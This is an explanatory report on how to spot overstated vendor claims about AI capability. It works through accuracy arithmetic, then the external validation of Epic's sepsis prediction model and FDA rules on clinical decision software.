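# Catching Overstated AI Capability Claims Before High-Stakes Institutions Rely on Them

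## What is an overstated AI claim, and how can it be measured?

Hospitals, schools, police forces, courts and government agencies buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read scans, mark essays, match faces and transcribe hearings. Few of these buyers can examine how a product works, so they rely largely on what the vendor tells them it can do. A capability claim is a statement that a system performs a given task, on given cases, at a given level. The claim is overstated if it is false, or stronger than the evidence held by whoever makes it. A vendor that guesses a figure has therefore overstated its claim even if the figure turns out to be right, because the buyer paid for knowledge that the vendor did not have.

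Regulators and lawyers call overstated AI claims "AI washing", by analogy with greenwashing. *AI Washing and the Law*, which Protzmann wrote for a US advertising self-regulator, defines it as exaggerating or misrepresenting a product's AI capabilities. Lawyers also use the term when companies exaggerate or misrepresent their use of AI to investors. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) attributes both AI washing and greenwashing to the difficulty outsiders have in verifying the claims.

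Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that debate about AI in public life often skips the question of whether the product works at all. They sorted 283 failures from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. Some systems attempted impossible tasks, some had engineering faults, and some broke down only after deployment. Another group, communication failures, included overstated capabilities. Raji and colleagues also point out that matching the vendor's own figures does not fully establish that a product works, since the vendor may have picked a specification that does not solve the buyer's problem.

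### The five parts of a claim

Suppose a brochure for X-ray software reads "detects lung cancer with 90% accuracy". Before anyone can test this claim, the vendor has to specify five things.

The first step in checking a capability claim is to identify the task. Marking a suspicious shadow on an image, for example, is a different task from deciding which patients need a further scan. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of a hiring system that predicts how long employees stay. An employer who reads a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence is using the system for a different task, and even accurate forecasts would not show that it measures diligence. A capability claim also depends on what counts as being able to do a task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses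 a definition from philosophy, under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", so one good demonstration is far from enough to establish a capability.

A claim may also cover cases that the tests did not. The vendor may have tested the software on adults with confirmed tumours and on healthy volunteers, while the hospital will use it on smokers with coughs, patients with old scars and badly positioned films. A similar gap exists for general-purpose language models. Executive Gov, a news site on US government business, reports that the US standards institute NIST now separates accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Score sheets usually give the first figure, even though buyers nearly always want the second.

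The third part is the measure, and "accuracy" is a poor one, as the arithmetic below shows. The fourth is the comparison. Ninety per cent may be worse than the hospital's radiologists usually achieve, but better than their results at four in the morning. NIST notes that many evaluations lack a human or other non-AI baseline, and that readers cannot interpret the results properly without one.

The operating conditions come last: the make of X-ray machine, the software version, the alert setting, and who acts on an alert and how soon. Srivastava (2026) argues in *R-BED* that a decision to deploy always concerns a configured system, meaning a model with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. Test results for the model alone do not establish how the configured system will perform.

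### Four kinds of overstatement

The crudest overstated claims are about AI that does not exist or whose work is done by people. For example, a town council might pay for an "AI" service to summarise planning objections overnight, when forty clerks abroad type the summaries. An accuracy test would not expose this, because the clerks may be very good, but sending ten times the usual volume without warning might. The council has misjudged the service's cost, speed, confidentiality and ability to grow. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* distinguishes fictitious AI, such as a rules-based workflow relabelled as "AI-powered", from overstated autonomy, such as a service advertised as fully automatic despite having people in the loop.

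A second kind of overstated claim rests on a true result but covers more cases than the result holds for. For example, a court might buy transcription software that the vendor says gets 97% of words right. The vendor measured this on newsreaders in a studio. The court's witnesses mumble, interrupt each other and speak in regional accents, so the court can't rely on that figure for their testimony.

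A performance measure can make a system look more capable than it is. For example, a school system might buy software advertised as 99% accurate at predicting which pupils will drop out within the year. If one pupil in a hundred drops out, a program that never flags anyone is also 99% accurate.

Finally, the vendor may have run no adequate test. Suppose a prison service buys software meant to pick out visitors carrying drugs, and the vendor promises that it "cuts smuggling by 60%". The number comes from one governor's impression of one month, in a prison that had also just acquired sniffer dogs. The software may work, but nobody, including the vendor, knows whether it does.

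These kinds overlap, and none requires a lie, but they call for different checks. A buyer detects hidden labour by looking at how the service runs, and a flattering measure by redoing the calculations. Narrow results call for external validation, which means testing the finished model on people or places whose data wasn't used to build it. Randomly splitting the developer's own data into training and test sets is a weaker check because, as Mukundan and colleagues explain, both sets can contain the same accidental cues, so a model can score well without the competence the vendor claims for it.

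### Measures of accuracy

Most of the systems in question flag some people or things and leave the rest unflagged. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Neither means much alone, since a system that flags everybody has perfect sensitivity. Raising the threshold for a flag usually lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a blood-test measure for prostate cancer. At a low threshold it caught 99.6% of serious cancers but correctly cleared only 3% of the men without one, while at a high threshold the figures were 72% and 57%. A vendor that quotes the sensitivity from one threshold and the specificity from another is describing performance that the system does not achieve at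 any single threshold.

The person who receives an alert needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends heavily on how common true cases are. Suppose the X-ray software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital uses it on 1,000 people, 10 of whom (1%) have cancer.

- Of the 10 people with cancer, the software flags 9.
- Of the 990 without it, the software wrongly flags 10%, which is 99.
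- That makes 108 alerts, of which 9 are right: about 8%.

In general terms, with prevalence standing for the share of true cases in the population:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose the vendor had tested the same software on 500 patients with cancer and 500 healthy patients. It would have flagged 450 of the patients with cancer and 50 of the healthy ones, so 90% of its alerts would have been right. This figure differs from the earlier one only because half the patients here have cancer, rather than one in a hundred. For half the alerts to be right at 1% prevalence, the specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.1%. Monaghan and colleagues add that sensitivity and specificity, which textbooks treat as fixed properties of a test, can also shift somewhat with the population.

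Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alert. Eleven false alarms for each real tumour may be tolerable if an alert leads to a second look at the film, but not if it leads to surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) formalises this trade-off. Doctors who act whenever the risk reaches 10% accept up to nine false alarms per true case. By that standard, 9 correct alerts justify at most 81 false ones. The software produced 99, so the hospital would do better to ignore it.

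Many products give each person a score instead of a yes or no, and vendors often summarize how well these scores perform with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. It is a fair way to compare models on the same patients because it has a clear meaning and does not depend on any one threshold. But it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would make the sickest patients appear to be in almost no danger, yet the AUROC would stay the same. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful.

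Checking a model's calibration can reveal errors that its AUROC does not show. A model is well calibrated if, among people to whom it assigns a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 turn out to be cases. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two heart-risk models with almost the same AUROC, 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual treatment threshold, the well-calibrated model selected 110 men in every 1,000, while the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206. Calibration can also differ between hospitals and change over time. A model from a university hospital full of very sick patients will tend to overestimate risk in a district hospital, and a model's calibration can drift within a single hospital as referral habits and treatments change. For a proper check, the 2019 article cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without. At 1% prevalence, a hospital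 would need to follow about 20,000 people to find 200 with the condition.

### Clean test runs and the rule of three

Vendors like to report that a system has never failed. How much that is worth depends on how often it could have. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, since any higher failure rate would produce such a clean run less than one time in twenty. Solving for p gives the exact form that Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive:

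upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger n, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report complication rates of zero, for n above 30.

| Trials, no failures | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
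|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

The same formula gives the number of trials a claim requires. Putting the upper limit on the failure rate below 10% takes 29 trials without a failure, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. A claim of "99.9% reliable" based on a two-week pilot with 200 cases is therefore overstated, even if the pilot had no failures.

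How much a test shows about an error rate depends on the number of cases in which that error could have occurred. If the software in the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays had caught all 10 cancers, its vendor could truthfully advertise 100% sensitivity in a trial of 1,000 people. But only 10 of those people had a cancer the software could miss, and catching all 10 is compatible with software that misses one cancer in four.

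The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that someone would have noticed a failure. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, warns that pages from one document, or invoices from one supplier, may not be independent observations. A thousand invoices in the same layout may amount to little more than one trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see "zero events" reported to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, in how many patients and for how long.

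### Reliance, and when to check

These tests can be run at any time, but a bad result does more damage the later it comes. An institution relies on a system when it has arranged staff, money or decisions around it, so that the system is hard to drop. A hospital that finds out during a trial that its X-ray software is poor loses the cost of the trial. If it finds out three years later, it may have let a radiologist's post lapse and rewritten its referral rules, and it has to reread old X-rays. The managers who approved the purchase also have their own reasons not to look closely for problems.

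*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment in which exaggerated descriptions of AI made people expect to perform better but did not change their actual results. If the same happens in hospitals and offices, staff enthusiasm is weak evidence that a pilot succeeded.

Someone can check a claim at four points. One is before sale, when the maker can test its product and a regulator can demand the results. Mukundan and colleagues note that NIST's voluntary framework calls for developers to demonstrate validity before deployment, and that the EU AI Act imposes legal duties on testing and accuracy for high-risk systems. A check at this stage can serve every later buyer, but it cannot cover each buyer's patients and machines.

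When buying a system, an institution can test it on its own records (local validation) or on held-back test data, which are cases the vendor has never seen and cannot tune the system to. The hospital could use last year's X-rays, for which it already knows who had cancer. An institution has the most bargaining power before it has paid. But every buyer must pay for its own testing, and many lack the staff to do it. In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to support evaluation during federal procurement.

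Checks made while a system is in use catch changes that happen after testing. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a record of the exact configuration it came from, so that a software update invalidates the results it affects. This scheme has not been tested empirically. Measurement also gets harder once staff act on the system's alerts, because when a warning leads to treatment that prevents the illness, the record looks the same as it would for a false alarm.

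After harm or a complaint, courts, regulators and auditors can force the disclosure of documents that no buyer could have obtained. The legal bar can be fairly low. Raji and colleagues explain that under US consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission has to show that a claim was misleading, but not that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone was in fact deceived. By the time these bodies step in, though, the institution usually relies on the system, and the people it misjudged have already suffered the consequences.

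## How did a sepsis model reach hundreds of hospitals before outsiders tested it?

Sepsis is a severe condition in which the body's inflammatory response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Prompt antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but the early signs are vague, and cases are often clear only in hindsight. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* notes that US health authorities also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. Hospitals therefore have an administrative as well as a clinical reason to want an early warning.

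In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It gives each adult inpatient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each item in a patient's record by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk. The items included age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication, including antibiotics.

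Epic set its sepsis model's weights using more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documentation, meaning that a patient with sepsis would score higher than one without it about four times in five.

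The model spread easily because it came as part of Epic's record system. A hospital that used the system already had the data and screens the model needed, and could use the model as supplied. Epic kept the documentation behind a customer login, so the people best placed to test the model were customers, many of whom had already switched it on. Testing it would have taken them little work. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the software had stored every score during normal operations, so researchers only had to pull the data and analyse it, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). But no customer was required to test the model, and hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time a large independent test appeared in 2021.

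### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported that test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores for 38,455 adult stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 with a definition of sepsis based largely on US public health and Medicare criteria. The AUROC was 0.63, far below the bottom of Epic's range. At the alert threshold of 6, the counts were as follows.

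- Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 6.6%.
- The model flagged 843 of these (33%) and missed 1,709 (67%).
- It also flagged 6,128 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis (17%), which makes its specificity 83%.
- In all it flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and 843 of those flags were right: 12%.

The formula for positive predictive value gives the same answer:

(0.33 × 0.066) ÷ (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 0.12

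There were fourteen hospital stays without sepsis for every one with it, so false alarms far outnumbered correct alerts. Even if the model had caught every case of sepsis while raising the same number of false alarms, only 29% of its alerts would have been correct. Random alerts would have been correct 6.6% of the time, and the model's actual alerts were correct a little less than twice as often.

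Staff often learned nothing new even from correct alerts. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospital stays it flagged.

### Why Epic's figure and Michigan's differ

Epic's developers had used a different definition of sepsis, counting a stay as sepsis if the hospital had billed it as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the Michigan paper, told the University of Michigan that billing practice varies between departments and hospitals, and that billing codes alone are a poor guide to who had sepsis. A model fitted to those codes therefore learns billing practices as well as signs of sepsis.

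The definition of sepsis can change a model's AUROC substantially, so a vendor could truthfully quote any of several figures. When Cull and colleagues tested the same first version against diagnosis codes in 2023, they got 0.83, the top of Epic's range. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, scoring the same predictions against three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under Medicare's quality-reporting criteria, which identified 2,366 patients with sepsis; 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the criteria researchers mostly use, which identified 5,832; and 0.85 under the public health surveillance definition, which identified 3,881.

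Epic's developers defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon. The model counts the order as a sign of sepsis, and its score jumps at 12:15. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 1:00. Measured against those criteria, the model predicted sepsis 45 minutes early, but its score only reflected the doctor's suspicion. Statisticians call this label leakage because the model's inputs contain information about the answer.

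Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from such scores. For 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, they took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as signs of treatment. Lactate is a chemical that builds up in the blood of very sick patients.

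| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so the alerts in the last row were no better than random ones. The middle row shows the conventional test, which still overstates the model's performance because in 85% of the stays with sepsis, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria. An earlier cut-off also gives the model fewer of the patient's test results, which may explain part of the fall in performance.

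The model's performance also varied between hospitals. Lyons and colleagues (2023) ran the first version on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists their results by site, which range from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the lowest figures, 0.54 and 0.56, had the most sepsis, at 12% of stays. The two with the highest had 4% and 5%. The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

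Differences between hospitals cannot explain the whole gap, though. If Epic's range had been right on average and hospitals varied around it, some of the nine should have fallen within it, but none did. More likely, definition and timing lowered the results everywhere, and differences between hospitals made them vary.

Conditions also change over time. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from the model rose sharply when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled operations. An alert threshold that was manageable for a ward in 2019 could overwhelm the same ward a year later.

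### Epic's reply and the second version

In a 2021 statement carried in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said the Michigan researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients. It said a higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms and suit ordinary ward staff. But Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic itself recommended. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms for any alert, but here it would also have missed more than the 67% of patients with sepsis that the model missed at 6. Nor could a different threshold have raised the AUROC from 0.63 to the claimed 0.76, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

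Singh thought that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides disagreed over how to define sepsis and its onset. Epic's figure correctly measured how well the scores identified hospital stays later billed as sepsis, with onset defined as the moment a clinician acted. But hospitals were buying a warning that would arrive before the clinician acted, and the figure overstated the evidence that the model could provide one.

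Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed several of these criticisms. It replaced the single formula with gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. It defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes. It also let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters to do so. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version.

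Independent tests have broadly confirmed that figure. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally. The AUROC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. When each version was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's.

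The new version also passed the test that the old one had failed. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90. A sepsis model can therefore still predict well with an early cut-off, which strengthens the case that the first version had relied on doctors' orders. The results from Mass General Brigham were more mixed. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC held steady when scores were limited to those before blood cultures and antibiotics, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they were limited to those before the first lactate order. Dutta and colleagues still describe the overall result as no significant degradation.

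The headline figures for version 2 exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, because the model cannot give reliable scores in that hour without a count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Almost none of those patients had sepsis, and a model can easily score them below a patient with a failing kidney, which raises the AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, where staff have to make the hard distinctions, it was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The patient mix is also a reason not to compare version 2's 0.89 with the 0.63 that the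 first version scored on Michigan inpatients. The side-by-side comparison by Wong, Currey and colleagues is the fair one, and it shows a real improvement that is smaller than the gap between those two scores.

Counting by patient can also hide false alarms. Most validations give each stay a single result, based on its highest score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared that method with checking the score hour by hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The study used 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, and the version of the model that had not been retrained locally. Counting by patient gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one, while checking hour by hour gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

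The difference is partly because the per-patient method doesn't count false alarms that a patient with sepsis sets off outside the eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis also had much shorter stays, typically under five hours, so they had fewer chances to set off a false alarm. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, apparently because early false alarms silenced later alerts that mattered. Locally retrained versions did better on similar tests, with an AUROC of 0.84 over eight hours at Mass General Brigham, so the model probably performed near its worst at Tufts.

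Sepsis-3 dates onset partly from when staff ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody treats never counts as a case. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Version 2's correct alerts came before onset by a median that ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours across the four health systems. At some hospitals, a typical alert may therefore arrive after doctors reviewing the case in hindsight would have wanted to start treatment.

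Hospitals were slow to abandon the first version. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still ran the original, four years after the Michigan test. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to test both versions silently side by side, with no alerts reaching staff, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Mass General Brigham, by contrast, ran version 2 for almost six months without showing clinicians the scores before considering whether to use it.

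### Epic's other models

Epic sells several other predictive models to the same customers. Patel and colleagues searched for all external validations of Epic's models published up to August 2025 and found 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. They pooled the AUROCs for each model and compared them with Epic's own.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Independent AUROC (95% interval) | Studies |
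|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (transfer to intensive care, or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 5 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 3 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 2 |

Patel and colleagues report that the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models fell below Epic's ranges, but the shortfalls are not equally serious. The readmission gap is 0.03, and Epic's figure came from a single hospital. The end-of-life gap is large, but two of the three studies covered only cancer patients, for whom the model may be less suited. The third covered 215,731 older adults and found an AUROC of 0.82, still below Epic's 0.89. The pooled sepsis figure rests on three studies, two of them from Michigan over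 overlapping periods, and leaves out the 0.83 that Cull and colleagues obtained using diagnosis codes. However, most of its weight comes from Lyons's nine hospitals, whose results all show a shortfall.

The Deterioration Index performed roughly as well as the vendor claimed, and so did the intensive care model in its one outside test. Hospitals record deaths and transfers to intensive care promptly and in much the same way, so the vendor and the outside testers were probably measuring the same thing. That cannot fully explain the results, because missed appointments are just as clear-cut, and the model that predicts them fell well short of the vendor's claim.

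Even if a model's average accuracy is reported correctly, the model may perform better or worse at a given hospital. Across individual tests, the Deterioration Index's AUROC ranged from 0.63, among COVID-19 patients, to 0.85. A model can also match its reported AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms. In a study of seven hospitals, at a threshold that caught half of the deteriorating patients, 6% of alerts were correct.

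Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run such models silently first, and to budget for local validation and later monitoring. They also warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, which would make the true averages even lower.

Some sepsis models have performed well outside the health systems that built them. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Duke University Health System's model, Sepsis Watch, on 205,005 emergency encounters at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites. The test used new patients, but it was not fully independent because the team included Duke researchers. Emergency departments also see many patients who are plainly not septic, which raises the AUROC here as it did in Boston. On a stricter measure,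 the share of alerts that are right averaged across all levels of sensitivity, Sepsis Watch scored between 18% and 25%. Epic's second version scored 24% on that measure at Mass General Brigham under Sepsis-3, though the comparison is rough because sepsis was not equally common in the two studies.

### Accurate alerts and patients' health

None of these figures measures whether patients do better. A mediocre alert that reaches someone with time to check may help more than an accurate one that arrives after treatment has begun or that busy staff dismiss.

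*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that the model performed worse at a children's health system than its vendor had reported, though some care improved after its introduction. The study covers two emergency departments where an alert prompted nurses to call a short team meeting about the child. After the model was introduced, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner, and their first antibiotics after 102 minutes instead of 112, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days went from 45 of 741 children with sepsis (6.1%) to 52 of 1,114 (4.7%). With so few deaths, that result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 0.7.

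Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after one hospital introduced alerts from the first version of Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues doubt this result because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a campaign against sepsis leads staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose that 100 patients are diagnosed with sepsis and 20 of them die. If new alerts prompt doctors to diagnose sepsis in 63 more mildly ill patients, all of whom would have survived anyway, the odds of death fall by 44% even though the same 20 patients die.

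Randomised trials avoid this problem because they assign the alert by chance. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. For some, a warning flag appeared in the record and a pharmacist received an automatic notice. These patients waited a median of 2.3 hours for antibiotics, against 3.0 hours under standard care, and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5. The trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so the pharmacist may account for most of the difference.

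Another trial found no benefit from a septic-shock alert. Researchers switched the alert on at different sites in random order and tracked whether patients received early treatment. With the alert, 39.0% did, compared with 38.9% without it. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, discusses this trial alongside a study of Epic's Deterioration Index. At the hospital in that study, a high score prompted a nurse and a doctor to discuss the patient together. The researchers compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who were presumably almost equally ill. Those just above were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need an escalation in care.

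*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower where an alert was in place. The studies covered different kinds of alert, so the result offers little guidance on any one product. The four-system and Mass General Brigham studies of version 2 of Epic's model did not measure whether fewer patients died.

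## What do regulators and hospitals check before a medical model is used?

No US federal rule requires a hospital to measure a model's accuracy on its own patients, so no customer had to test Epic's sepsis model. Existing federal checks cover only some models, and most of these checks rely on evidence the vendor supplies.

| Who acts | What they do | Which models | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
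| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Reviews the maker's evidence of safety and effectiveness | Software that counts as a medical device | Yes, usually before sale |
| Record-system vendor | Discloses facts about its models to users | Predictive models supplied with a federally certified record system | Until 28 December 2026 |
| Hospital, under civil rights law | Looks for discrimination | Tools that support decisions about patients | Yes, with "reasonable efforts" |
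| Hospital, by its own choice | Measures accuracy on its own patients | Any | No |

### Which software the FDA reviews

In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the FDA's hands. The law firm Covington (2026) lists four conditions that a program must meet to escape review:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
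- It supports or advises a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

Under the first condition, X-ray software stays under review, and most of the AI devices on the FDA's public list are for radiology. A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests a drug, citing the guideline behind the suggestion, can be exempt from review. The vendor does not have to apply to the FDA for an exemption, so it makes the initial decision about whether its program qualifies.

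The current guidance on these conditions, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January 2026. It replaced a 6 January version, which had loosened parts of the 2022 policy. Under the 2022 text, software had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption. The FDA now says it will not enforce its rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington notes that the FDA did not explain how developers should decide whether only one recommendation is appropriate, and that the guidance never addresses AI directly. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment.

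The FDA's position on urgent decisions barely changed. It still holds that a clinician with minutes to act may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for time-critical decisions generally fails the fourth condition. According to the research-training provider CITI Program, sepsis and stroke alerts therefore still count as devices. Yet a model of a kind the FDA says it regulates can still reach patients without FDA review. Epic's sepsis model had spread to hundreds of hospitals years before April 2024, when the FDA authorised its first AI tool for sepsis, made by another company, Prenosis.

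On 7 January 2026, the FDA also withdrew a 2017 guidance document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The document asked makers to show that a program's output relates to the medical condition, that the program computes the output correctly, and that the output serves its purpose in the intended patients.

### What FDA clearance proves

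The FDA requires the most evidence for high-risk devices, whose makers usually have to run clinical trials. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through an easier route, 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety.

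Clearance is therefore evidence that FDA staff have examined the maker's test results and found the product comparable to an older one. It doesn't establish that patients do better when doctors use the product, or that it will perform as well on a particular hospital's machines. Performance can also decline over a series of these comparisons. Suppose the first program finds 90% of collapsed lungs. A rival compared with it finds 88%, in a test too small to distinguish 88% from 90%, and a third program finds 86% and names the rival as its predicate. Each comparison looks acceptable, but the third program misses 14 cases in 100 where the first missed 10. FDA reviewers can stop this decline because they also look at the test results themselves.

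Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced these chains in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (2023). More than a third of the AI devices they studied descended from a device that contained no AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one generation to the next.

In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. Makers had tested 126 of the devices only on data collected in the past, and the summaries for 93 reported no test at more than one site. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues searched more widely for *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), which covers 521 authorised devices. They found published validation on past patient data for 144 devices and prospective validation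 for 148, including 22 randomised trials. They found no published clinical validation for the other 226, or 43%. Some of those makers may have given the FDA unpublished test results, but hospitals can't use those results to choose between products.

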